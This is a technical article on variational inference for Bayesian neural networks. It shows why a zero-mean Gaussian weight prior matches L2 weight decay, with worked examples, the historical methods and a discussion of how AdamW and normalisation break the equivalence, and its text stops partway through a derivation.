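# Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks and the Match Between Gaussian Weight Priors and L2 Weight Decay

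## Neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed value for each as in an ordinary network. It makes a prediction by averaging the predictions of many settings of the weights, each counted in proportion to its probability given the training data. Where the settings disagree, the average is less certain, so its predictions can reflect how much the data leave uncertain.

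Nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights for a network of useful size. Variational inference uses optimisation to find the best approximation from a simpler family, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. It also needs a prior, a starting assumption about which weights are plausible. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which under certain conditions is equivalent to L2 weight decay, the common practice of shrinking a network's weights during training.

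### Weights, loss and overconfidence

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. We write $w$ for the list of all $D$ weights and $f(x, w)$ for the output at input $x$. In classification, a final softmax step turns the outputs into class probabilities, which are positive and sum to one.

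Training uses $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its correct label. The training loss measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, and gradient descent lowers it by changing the weights in many small steps. The common losses are negative log-probabilities, averaged over examples:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

For a classifier, the negative log-likelihood $-\log p(y \mid x, w)$ is the cross-entropy. For regression, it gives squared error if the labels equal the network's output plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, because then $p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp(-(y - f(x,w))^2 / 2s^2)$. Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* starts from this view, treating "neural networks as probabilistic models, and learning as statistical inference".

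Predictions are overconfident when the probabilities assigned to them exceed the frequency with which they are correct. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the classifiers of the time were badly miscalibrated, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that newer architectures are often better calibrated without any correction. This improvement applies to inputs similar to the training data. Far from that data, overconfidence results from the structure of the network, at least for ReLU networks. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a 2019 result that the confidence of a prediction becomes arbitrarily high as the input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. Far enough along such a line, the network is linear, so the gaps between its class outputs keep growing and the softmax assigns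 a probability close to 1 to one class.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

The Bayesian treatment needs four distributions. The prior is the distribution over the weights before any data come in:

$$p(w) = \prod_{j=1}^{D} \mathcal{N}(w_j;\, 0,\, \sigma_p^2).$$

The zero-mean Gaussian prior is largely a convenience. Individual weights have no obvious meaning, and Arbel and colleagues point out that it is hard to formulate any sensible prior because the relationship between weights and functions is obscure. The single $\sigma_p$ is also a simplification. In practice, each layer typically gets its own variance, according to Grosse and Ba's lecture slides, *Bayesian Neural Nets*.

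The likelihood is the probability the network assigns to all the training labels when its weights equal $w$:

$$p(\text{data} \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w) = e^{-N L(w)}.$$

The posterior is the distribution over the weights after the data have had their effect, and Bayes' rule gives it:

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\text{data})}, \qquad p(\text{data}) = \int p(\text{data} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

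The denominator, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the whole prior. The predictive distribution, finally, is the prediction at a new input $x_*$ averaged over the posterior:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \text{data}) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} p(y_* \mid x_*, w_k).$$

The sum on the right is the Monte Carlo average of the network's predicted probabilities over $S$ weight settings $w_k$ drawn from the posterior.

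### One weight, worked through

With one weight and no non-linearity all of this has an exact answer. Let $y = wx + \text{noise}$, with noise standard deviation $s = 0.5$ and prior standard deviation $\sigma_p = 1$, and take three training points $(x, y)$: (0.5, 1.1), (1.0, 1.7) and (1.5, 3.2). The logarithm of prior times likelihood is

$$-\frac{w^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \sum_i \frac{(y_i - w x_i)^2}{2 s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

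This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is a Gaussian. Collecting the terms in $w^2$ and $w$ gives its variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{\sum x_i^2}{s^2} = 1 + \frac{3.5}{0.25} = 15, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{s^2} = \frac{1}{15}\cdot\frac{7.05}{0.25} = 1.88.$$

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. The prior's precision of 1 and the data's precision of 14 add to give a posterior precision of 15. The least-squares estimate of the weight is 2.01, and the prior moves it one fifteenth of the way to zero.

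At a new input $x_*$, the predictive distribution is Gaussian with mean $\mu x_*$ and variance $s^2 + \sigma^2 x_*^2$. The input $x_* = 1$ lies among the training points, and $x_* = 10$ lies far outside them.

| Input | Predicted mean | Variance from noise | Variance from the weight | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 0.25 | 6.67 | 2.63 |

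If the weight were fixed at 1.88, the predictive standard deviation would be 0.5 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 10$. Under the posterior, it differs between the two inputs because the weight varies. Plausible draws of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1 give similar outputs at $x = 1$, but at $x = 10$ they give 16, 19 and 21.

Even the wide interval at $x = 10$ depends on the assumption of a straight line. If the true relationship bends at $x = 3$, the posterior over slopes cannot represent the bend, and 18.8 ± 2.63 may be badly wrong.

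### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the weights

The two variance columns show epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the weight, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the noise. More data of the same sort reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. With a hundred copies of each training point, the posterior precision rises to 1,401 and the weight's contribution to the variance at $x = 10$ falls from 6.67 to 0.07, while the noise variance stays at 0.25.

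The same split works for any set of sampled regression networks that each output a mean and a variance. The average of their variances is the aleatoric part and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. In classification, the averaged probability alone cannot separate the two. The average is 50% if every sampled network gives 50% to each of two classes, and also if half of them give 99% to one class and half give 99% to the other, though the networks' predictions differ only in the second case. The usual remedy is to subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged one (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is). The difference is zero in the first case and 0.64 in the second, against a maximum of 0.69. However, Gillis and Trappenberg describe work from 2023 in which this difference was too low when the sampled predictions were all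 vague but vague in different ways.

They also call the division a modelling convention, which seems right. If the scatter in $y$ depends on a second quantity that nobody recorded, adding that quantity as an input turns part of the "irreducible" noise into something a model can learn.

### Why a network's posterior cannot be computed

The one-weight integral was easy because the exponent was quadratic. In a network three things go wrong together.

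The most obvious difficulty is the number of weights. Neal's test network had two inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, for a total of 82 weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take $10^{82}$ evaluations of the training loss, and current networks have millions or billions of weights.

The likelihood of a neural network is a complicated non-linear function of its weights, so the posterior is not Gaussian and no formula exists for the evidence. The number of weights alone would not cause this problem, since linear regression with a Gaussian prior reduces to matrix algebra however many weights it has.

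The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes. Relabelling the hidden units of Neal's network leaves its function unchanged, so each mode has up to 16! (about $2 \times 10^{13}$) identical copies. Any one copy is enough for prediction, because they all give the same predictions. Other modes correspond to different functions, so leaving them out can change the predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg cite experiments by Fort and colleagues (2020) in which networks trained from different random starts ended in distinct modes, while the common variational approximations stayed around a single mode.

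Three families of methods approximate the posterior distribution over the weights. Sampling methods, which are the reference standard when they are computationally feasible, simulate a chain of weight settings that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The Laplace approximation finds one peak of the posterior by ordinary training and fits a Gaussian to the curvature there. Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. The best-known sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needs the entire training set for every update, as Grosse and Ba note. This is the main reason the other two families, which need less computation, exist.

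### KL divergence and the test scores

"Closest" needs a definition, and variational inference uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\, dw.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For a Gaussian $q$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a Gaussian $p$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, it equals

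$$\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

In the one-weight example, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 2.65, but swapping the two distributions raises it to 32.2.

Variational inference minimizes the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which has the approximation $q$ as its first argument and the true posterior $p$ as its second. Regions where $q$ is close to zero therefore contribute almost nothing, even if the posterior has plenty of probability there. If a posterior had $K$ equal and well-separated modes and $q$ matched one of them perfectly, the divergence would be only $\log K$. With two modes, $q$ would miss half of the posterior and the divergence would be 0.69.

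Two scores are common in tests of these predictions. One is the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, which is the average of $-\log p(y_* \mid x_*, \text{data})$ over test examples. Lower is better. A prediction that gives the right class 90% scores 0.11, one that gives it 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6. The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average no forecaster can improve the score by stating probabilities other than the true ones. For a Bayesian network, the probabilities should be averaged over sampled weights before taking the logarithm. If two sampled networks give the right class 90% and 10%, their averaged prediction scores 0.69, whereas the mean of their separate scores is 1.20.

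Expected calibration error sorts $n$ test predictions into bins $b$ by stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 80 are correct, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Calibration error depends on the choice of bins and can be low even for a useless classifier. For example, a classifier that always assigns 50% to each of two equally common classes has zero calibration error, but its negative log-likelihood would be poor. Both scores, when computed on data like the training set, are weak guides to how a model behaves on different kinds of data.

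### Early history

The first approach was to fit a Gaussian around a peak of the posterior. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used this fit to obtain error bars on a network's weights and outputs. He also compared models by their evidence, which automatically penalises models that are too flexible. Within a few years, *A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning* rejected the Gaussian fit because the posterior has several modes, and questioned its accuracy even near one mode when the network is large relative to the amount of data.

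Neal avoided a Gaussian approximation by sampling. He tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 200 noisy examples linking two joint angles to the position of the hand. One run took 500,000 gradient evaluations over the full training set, about four hours on a machine of the time. Averaging the outputs of the last 250 networks in the run gave a squared test error of 0.00559, slightly better than anything conventional training achieved, without a validation set. More interestingly, the spread of the sampled outputs widened for inputs outside the training region, as it does in the one-weight formula. Neal developed the approach further in the book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996).

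Hinton and van Camp brought variational inference to neural networks from data compression in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined sending a network and its errors to a receiver who knows only the inputs. Noisy weights take fewer bits to send than precise ones but make the errors larger. They gave each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, and showed that the expected number of bits needed to send a noisy weight equals the KL divergence of its Gaussian from an agreed prior. Variational inference still minimises the expected error plus these KL divergences. They could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs.

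*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) attributed the method's lack of widespread use over the previous eighteen years to that restriction. Instead of computing exact integrals, Graves estimated the expected error from random draws of the weights, which works for almost any network. Bayes by Backprop built on this approach in 2015. On a speech-recognition network with 139,536 weights, learning the means and variances gave a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for plain training and 27.4% with an L2 penalty. The comparison slightly favours the variational network, which needed no validation set and so trained on 184 more recordings. Graves also found that predicting with the single most probable setting of the weights, without noise, worked well in practice. The distribution over weights acted mainly as a regulariser to reduce overfitting, and its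 use as a measure of uncertainty went largely untested.

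## Why a zero-mean Gaussian prior is an L2 penalty

In his speech experiment, Graves compared his variational network with an L2 penalty, but the two methods are closely related. Training with an L2 penalty searches for the most probable weights given the data and a zero-mean Gaussian prior, and the strength of the penalty sets the width of that prior. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, but papers still make mistakes converting between penalty strength and prior width because the conversion depends on how the loss and penalty are scaled.

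### From the posterior to the penalty

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the setting of the weights at which the posterior density is highest. To find it, take the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns the highest point into the lowest and the products into sums:

$$-\log p(w \mid \text{data}) = -\log p(\text{data} \mid w) - \log p(w) + \log p(\text{data}).$$

The first term on the right is $N L(w)$, the training loss summed over examples. Inserting the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_p^2)$ for each of the $D$ weights gives

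$$-\log p(w) = \frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j^2 + \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_p^2).$$

Neither $\log p(\text{data})$ nor the last term above depends on $w$, so dropping them does not move the minimum. With $\|w\|^2$ for the sum of squared weights, what remains is

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \left[ N L(w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\|w\|^2 \right].$$

Dividing by $N$ does not move the minimum either:

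$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \left[ L(w) + \frac{1}{2N\sigma_p^2}\|w\|^2 \right].$$

Ordinary training with an L2 penalty minimises $L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. The two objectives are the same if

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \sigma_p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\lambda}}.$$

The prior precision is therefore $N\lambda$. Here $N$ is the size of the whole training set, even when each gradient step uses a small batch, because the average loss over a random batch is an estimate of $L(w)$.

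The same steps turn any prior into a penalty. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) note in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, gives a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. A Gaussian prior gives a squared penalty because its exponent is quadratic, and that penalty is centered at zero only because the prior has mean zero.

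A mean of zero can be a bad choice. Huang, Siniscalchi and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum a Posteriori Adaptation of Network Parameters in Deep Models*, adapted a speech recogniser to new speakers by training one extra layer of 216 × 216 weights. This layer starts as the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, so shrinking it towards zero would erase the signal. They estimated a mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$ for each weight from layers fitted to the training speakers. This gives a penalty proportional to $\sum_j (w_j - m_j)^2 / v_j$, which is the ordinary L2 penalty when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. With 40 sentences per speaker, the word error rate fell to 7.92%, from 8.22% without the prior and 8.84% without adaptation. The prior made almost no difference with five or ten sentences, where a good prior should help most.

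The match also depends on how training proceeds. The MAP estimate is the lowest point of the objective, but gradient descent on a network stops at one of many low points, so a trained network is only loosely a MAP estimate. Some optimisers apply weight decay in a way that isn't equivalent to an L2 penalty, and normalisation layers change the effect of weight decay.

### Numbers and conventions

With $N = 50{,}000$ training examples and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the prior precision is $50{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 25$, so $\sigma_p = 0.2$ and about 95% of weights drawn from the prior lie between −0.4 and 0.4. A common default prior for Bayesian networks is $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, for which Chang (2021) writes out the variational objective in *Bayesian Neural Networks*. For the same $N$, this prior corresponds to $\lambda = 1/50{,}000 = 0.00002$, a penalty 25 times weaker. An experiment that compares a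 variational network using the default prior with an ordinary network using weight decay 0.0005 therefore changes the prior as well as the method.

The formula $\sigma_p = 1/\sqrt{N\lambda}$ holds when the loss is averaged over examples and the penalty includes the factor ½; other conventions give a different $\sigma_p$. The last column of the table uses $N = 50{,}000$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and, for regression, noise with standard deviation $s = 0.5$.

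| Training objective | Prior precision | $\sigma_p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-likelihood + $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $N\lambda$ | 0.20 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood + $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $2N\lambda$ | 0.14 |
| Summed negative log-likelihood + $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Summed negative log-likelihood + $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $2\lambda$ | 32 |
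| Half the mean squared error + $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $N\lambda/s^2$ | 0.10 |
| Mean squared error + $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $N\lambda/(2s^2)$ | 0.14 |

In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.sgd*, the weight-decay setting adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient. Since $\lambda w$ is the gradient of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, the first row applies when the classification loss is averaged.

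The squared-error rows need the noise variance because the negative log-likelihood of a regression network is squared error divided by $2s^2$. Anyone who trains on half the squared error and never mentions noise has in effect assumed $s = 1$. The regression with one weight and three training points gives a check. It has $\sigma_p = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, so the matching coefficient is $\lambda = s^2/(N\sigma_p^2) = 0.25/3 = 0.083$. Minimising half the mean squared error plus this penalty gives

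$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + N\lambda} = \frac{7.05}{3.5 + 0.25} = 1.88,$$

which is the posterior mean from the exact calculation. A Gaussian has its peak at its mean.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) correctly gives the fourth row: a penalty $c\|w\|^2$ added to the negative log-likelihood corresponds to a prior proportional to $e^{-c\|w\|^2}$, which has variance $1/(2c)$. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, by Band, Rudner and colleagues, omits the factor ½ when it pairs a prior of precision $\lambda$ with the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ added to the summed loss. That penalty corresponds to a prior of precision $2\lambda$, whose standard deviation is 29% smaller than the stated one. The error does no harm to the ordinary network if $\lambda$ is chosen by a search over values, but it matters if the tuned $\lambda$ is then used as the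 prior precision of a variational network.

Omitting the factor $N$ causes a much larger error. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) equates weight decay $\lambda$ with the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/\lambda)$ for a loss averaged over $N$ examples, but the derivation gives $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(N\lambda))$. The paper then treats $\lambda = 1$ as matching its prior when it compares its method with the AdamW optimiser. With 100 examples, that setting would give a prior standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the intended 1. With 50,000 examples, the standard deviation would be 224 times too small.

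### A fixed penalty and a growing data set

A prior describes the weights before any data arrive, so its width should not depend on how many examples there are. With a fixed $\lambda$, however, the implied prior narrows as the number of examples grows. For $\lambda = 0.0005$, the implied $\sigma_p$ is 0.63 for 5,000 examples, 0.2 for 50,000 and 0.02 for five million.

Suppose each of the three training points in the one-weight regression is repeated 100 times. If $\sigma_p$ stays at 1, the data overwhelm the prior and the MAP estimate moves from 1.88 to 2.013, almost the least-squares value of 2.014. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.083 instead, the estimate remains at exactly 1.88 because neither the average loss nor the penalty has changed, but the implied prior is ten times narrower. Keeping the prior fixed requires $\lambda$ to fall in proportion to $1/N$.

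People who tune $\lambda$ on a validation set usually have no prior in mind, and they may well be right to keep it from falling that fast. Their choice just cannot count as a belief held before seeing the data. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, describes a Bayesian way of letting the data choose. His objective is $\beta E_D + \alpha E_W$, where $E_D$ is half the summed squared error, $E_W$ is half the sum of squared weights, $\beta$ is the noise precision $1/s^2$ (not the KL weight for which this symbol also serves) and $\alpha$ is the prior precision. He picks the $\alpha$ that maximises the evidence. Under a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, that value satisfies

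$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective number of weights that the data determine well. For the original three-point regression, this gives a prior standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 1, and the estimate rises from 1.88 to 1.98.

MacKay gave every input variable its own $\alpha$, which amounts to a separate weight-decay coefficient for the weights leaving each input. Irrelevant inputs should end up with large coefficients and small weights. His entry won a 1993 competition to predict a building's energy use, and its networks for the first part of the contest had 28 such constants each. The separate constants had mixed results on the test data. Replacing them with three shared ones raised the error on electricity from 64.7 to 71.2 but lowered it on heating water from 0.532 to 0.495. His networks were small, and he computed the full matrix of error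 bars on the weights, which he thought took little computation for a few hundred weights.

### The peak moves when the coordinates change

Another weakness of the MAP estimate is that it depends on the coordinates used for the weights. A density is probability per unit of some coordinate, so a change of coordinates can move its peak even though the model stays the same.

Take the posterior of the one-weight regression, a Gaussian with mean 1.88 and precision 15, and describe the same weight by its reciprocal, $u = 1/w$. The density of $u$ is the density of $w$ multiplied by $|dw/du| = w^2$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

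$$-15\,(w - 1.88) + \frac{2}{w} = 0,$$

and the solution at the main peak is $w = 1.95$. So the most probable value of $1/w$ is not the reciprocal of the most probable value of $w$. Describing the weight by its cube, $v = w^3$, is more destructive. The density now carries the factor $1/(3w^2)$, which is infinite at $w = 0$, and the MAP estimate is zero whatever the data. Qiu and colleagues use this trick in general form: with the coordinate $(w - w_0)^3$, any value $w_0$ that one likes becomes the MAP estimate.

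The posterior is the same in all three descriptions. Each gives a 68% probability that $w$ lies between 1.62 and 2.14, and an average prediction of 1.88 at $x = 1$. A change of coordinates preserves probability, so it also preserves averages over the posterior.

Wolpert argued in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* that people want the most probable function, which the most probable weights do not always produce. Finding that function requires adding a term to the training objective to account for how fast the outputs change with the weights. He also showed that the posterior average over functions does not need this correction.

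Qiu and colleagues found two problems with searching for the most probable function. The extra term gives infinite density to degenerate solutions, such as those where two hidden units become identical, and calculating it exactly takes too much computation for large networks. They developed a faster approximation for image classifiers and other networks. In their 2023 tests, ordinary MAP training often matched the approximation's accuracy, though the approximation tended to improve calibration. The theoretical objection to MAP is sound, but MAP seems to lose little accuracy in the usual coordinates.

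*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows how to keep the peak from shifting. The peak shifts because the standard formula uses a different measure of volume in each coordinate system. If we fix a measure of volume in the original coordinates and transform it together with the density, the peak stays at the same weight, here 1.88, in every coordinate system. This makes calculations consistent, but it does not explain why we should measure volume in $w$ rather than $1/w$, a choice that has to come from somewhere other than Bayes' rule.

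The prior does change in a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a program stores a number $v$ and uses $w = 0.1v$ as the weight. Weight decay of 0.0005 on $v$ is equivalent to weight decay of 0.05 on $w$. With 50,000 examples, the prior standard deviation of $w$ is then 0.02, instead of the 0.2 it would be if the decay of 0.0005 applied directly to $w$. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that two standard ways of parameterizing wide networks differ by this kind of scaling, so the same Gaussian on the stored numbers gives two different priors.

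*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) shows that a Gaussian approximation based on the curvature of the loss can assign different uncertainties to two weight settings that compute the same function. Only the exact posterior avoids this dependence on how the function is parameterized.

### What the prior implies for the units

A Gaussian prior on the weights says little directly about the quantities inside the network. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, worked out part of what it implies. They fixed an input, drew all the weights from independent zero-mean Gaussians and asked how often a unit's value would be extreme. For a unit $U$ in layer $\ell$ the answer is

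$$P(|U| \ge u) \le \exp\!\left(-u^{2/\ell}/K\right)$$

for some constant $K$, and no larger exponent than $2/\ell$ will do. In the first layer the exponent is 2, as for a Gaussian. In the second it is 1, as for an exponential distribution, and from there the tails grow heavier with every layer.

With Gaussian priors on the weights, units in deeper layers take extreme values more often because each layer multiplies the previous layer's random outputs by more Gaussian weights. A first-layer unit before its non-linearity is a sum of fixed inputs weighted by Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian. A second-layer unit sums products of Gaussian weights and random first-layer outputs, and such products take extreme values more often than their factors. For example, the product of two independent standard Gaussians has variance 1, like each factor, but exceeds 5 in absolute value about 0.2% of the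 time, compared with less than 0.0001% for a single standard Gaussian.

The proof needs a non-linearity that grows linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does. With a bounded one, such as tanh, the units after the non-linearity cannot take extreme values. In the paper's simulation, which drew 100,000 sets of weights for an untrained 100-layer ReLU network, the tails became heavier with depth. A follow-up, *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021), describes the tails more accurately and covers weight priors that are themselves heavy-tailed.

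Vladimirova and colleagues read the result as a penalty on units. Taking the negative logarithm of the approximate density gives squared values in the first layer, absolute values in the second and $|U|^{2/\ell}$ in layer $\ell$. From the second layer on, these penalties tend to push some values exactly to zero, so weight decay would favour sparse activity in deep layers. This reading goes further than the theorem, which concerns the tails of the density, while sparsity depends on its shape near zero. The penalty also omits a term for the dependence between units. Finally, weight decay finds the peak of the density over weights, and the peak over units is a different point because a change of variables, such as from $w$ to $1/w$, moves the peak.

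The tail result is consistent with Neal's result, later extended to deep networks, that units become Gaussian as layers grow infinitely wide and the weight variance shrinks in inverse proportion to width. At any finite width the far tails are heavier than Gaussian, but in a wide layer they may contain very little probability.

### What a single setting of the weights leaves out

Training with an L2 penalty finds the mode of the posterior but not the rest of it. In the one-weight regression, raising the noise $s$ from 0.5 to 1 and the prior $\sigma_p$ from 1 to 2 leaves the ratio of the two variances unchanged. The matching penalty depends only on that ratio, so weight decay gives the same MAP estimate of 1.88 in both cases, even though the posterior standard deviation of the weight doubles from 0.26 to 0.52.

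A classifier at its MAP estimate still outputs probabilities, which can express noise in the labels, but Band and colleagues note that it cannot capture epistemic uncertainty. It has only one setting of the weights, so the entropy difference that measures disagreement between settings is zero for every input, however far from the training data.

The peak is also unrepresentative of the distribution when there are many weights. A prior with $\sigma_p = 0.2$ over a million weights is densest where all of them are zero, which gives a network that ignores its input. But in practically every draw, the length of the weight vector, $\|w\|$, is close to $0.2 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 200$, because there is vastly more volume at that distance than near zero. MacKay warned that maximising a probability in many dimensions can give unrepresentative results. He was discussing penalty constants, but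 the same geometry applies to weights.

Weight decay can take part in producing a whole distribution if training adds noise. *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning work through gradient descent in continuous time, with a decay term $\gamma w$ and random noise of variance $\nu$ per unit of time. The weights never settle. In the long run they visit each setting with a frequency proportional to

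$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma}{\nu}\|w\|^2\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{\nu}\,N L(w)\right),$$

when the loss is the summed negative log-likelihood. At $\nu = 2$ the second factor is the likelihood and the first is a Gaussian prior of precision $\gamma$, so the weights are samples from the exact posterior, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty that a MAP estimate lacks. The amount of noise has to be right: halving $\nu$ squares both factors and gives a distribution more concentrated than the posterior.

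## When weight decay does not act as a Gaussian prior

The conversion $\sigma_p = 1/\sqrt{N\lambda}$ requires an optimiser that converges to a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, and an unpenalised loss that changes when the weights shrink. Much of current practice violates at least one of these conditions. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights in a way that matches no fixed penalty. Normalisation layers make a network's output independent of the size of the weights that feed them, so shrinking those weights lowers the L2 penalty without changing the unpenalised loss.

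### Three update rules

Write $g$ for the gradient of the average loss on the current batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + \lambda w) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g.$$

Adding $\lambda w$ to the gradient and shrinking the weights by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ are here the same operation.

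The optimiser Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$. Weights whose gradients are usually large therefore take smaller steps. With an L2 penalty in the loss, $\lambda w$ enters both averages ($\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are averaging constants, unrelated to the KL weight, and a small start-up correction is omitted):

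$$\tilde g = g + \lambda w, \quad m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\tilde g, \quad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\tilde g^2, \quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

AdamW computes $m$ and $v$ from $g$ alone and shrinks the weights separately, which is why people call its decay "decoupled":

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w.$$

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. They noticed that common software ran the second rule under the name "weight decay", and they proved that no single L2 coefficient makes the second rule take the same steps as the third. Their formula does not multiply the shrinkage by the learning rate, so their coefficient equals $\eta\lambda$ in the notation used here. At a learning rate of 0.1, their coefficient of 0.00005 corresponds to an L2 coefficient of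 0.0005.

### Where each rule comes to rest

A MAP estimate satisfies $\nabla L(w) + \lambda w = 0$. The penalised gradient is zero at such a point, so it does not move SGD away. The same holds for Adam when the penalty is included in the gradient, because dividing zero by $\sqrt{v}$ still gives zero. *A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* (2026) proves a stronger version for a variant of Adam: under conditions that include positive curvature at the optimum, the averaged weights converge to the penalised optimum regardless of the scaling.

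AdamW rests somewhere else. Write $s_j = \sqrt{v_j} + \epsilon$ for the gradient scale of weight $j$. The update is zero when $\nabla_j L(w)/s_j + \lambda w_j = 0$, and multiplying by $s_j$ gives

$$\nabla_j L(w) + \lambda s_j w_j = 0.$$

If we hold $s_j$ fixed, this is the stationary condition for the loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j s_j w_j^2$. Each weight has its own penalty strength $\lambda s_j$, and so its own prior precision $N\lambda s_j$. Loshchilov and Hutter proved the corresponding result for an optimiser with a fixed scaling. The table uses $N = 50{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$.

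| Update rule | Penalty on weight $j$ | Matching $\sigma_p$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 | $\frac{\lambda}{2} w_j^2$ | 0.045 |
| Adam with L2 | $\frac{\lambda}{2} w_j^2$ | 0.045 |
| AdamW, $s_j = 0.01$ | $\frac{\lambda s_j}{2} w_j^2$ | 0.45 |
| AdamW, $s_j = 0.0001$ | $\frac{\lambda s_j}{2} w_j^2$ | 4.5 |

The AdamW rows are priors only in a loose sense, because $s_j$ depends on the data and the batch size. When sampling noise dominates the gradients, making the batch four times larger halves $s_j$ and widens the implied prior by 41%.

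Holding $s_j$ fixed is also an idealisation. Suppose AdamW trains on the whole data set at once and comes to rest. Then $m$ equals the gradient, $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value, and the condition becomes

$$\nabla_j L(w) = -\frac{\epsilon\lambda w_j}{1 - \lambda |w_j|}.$$

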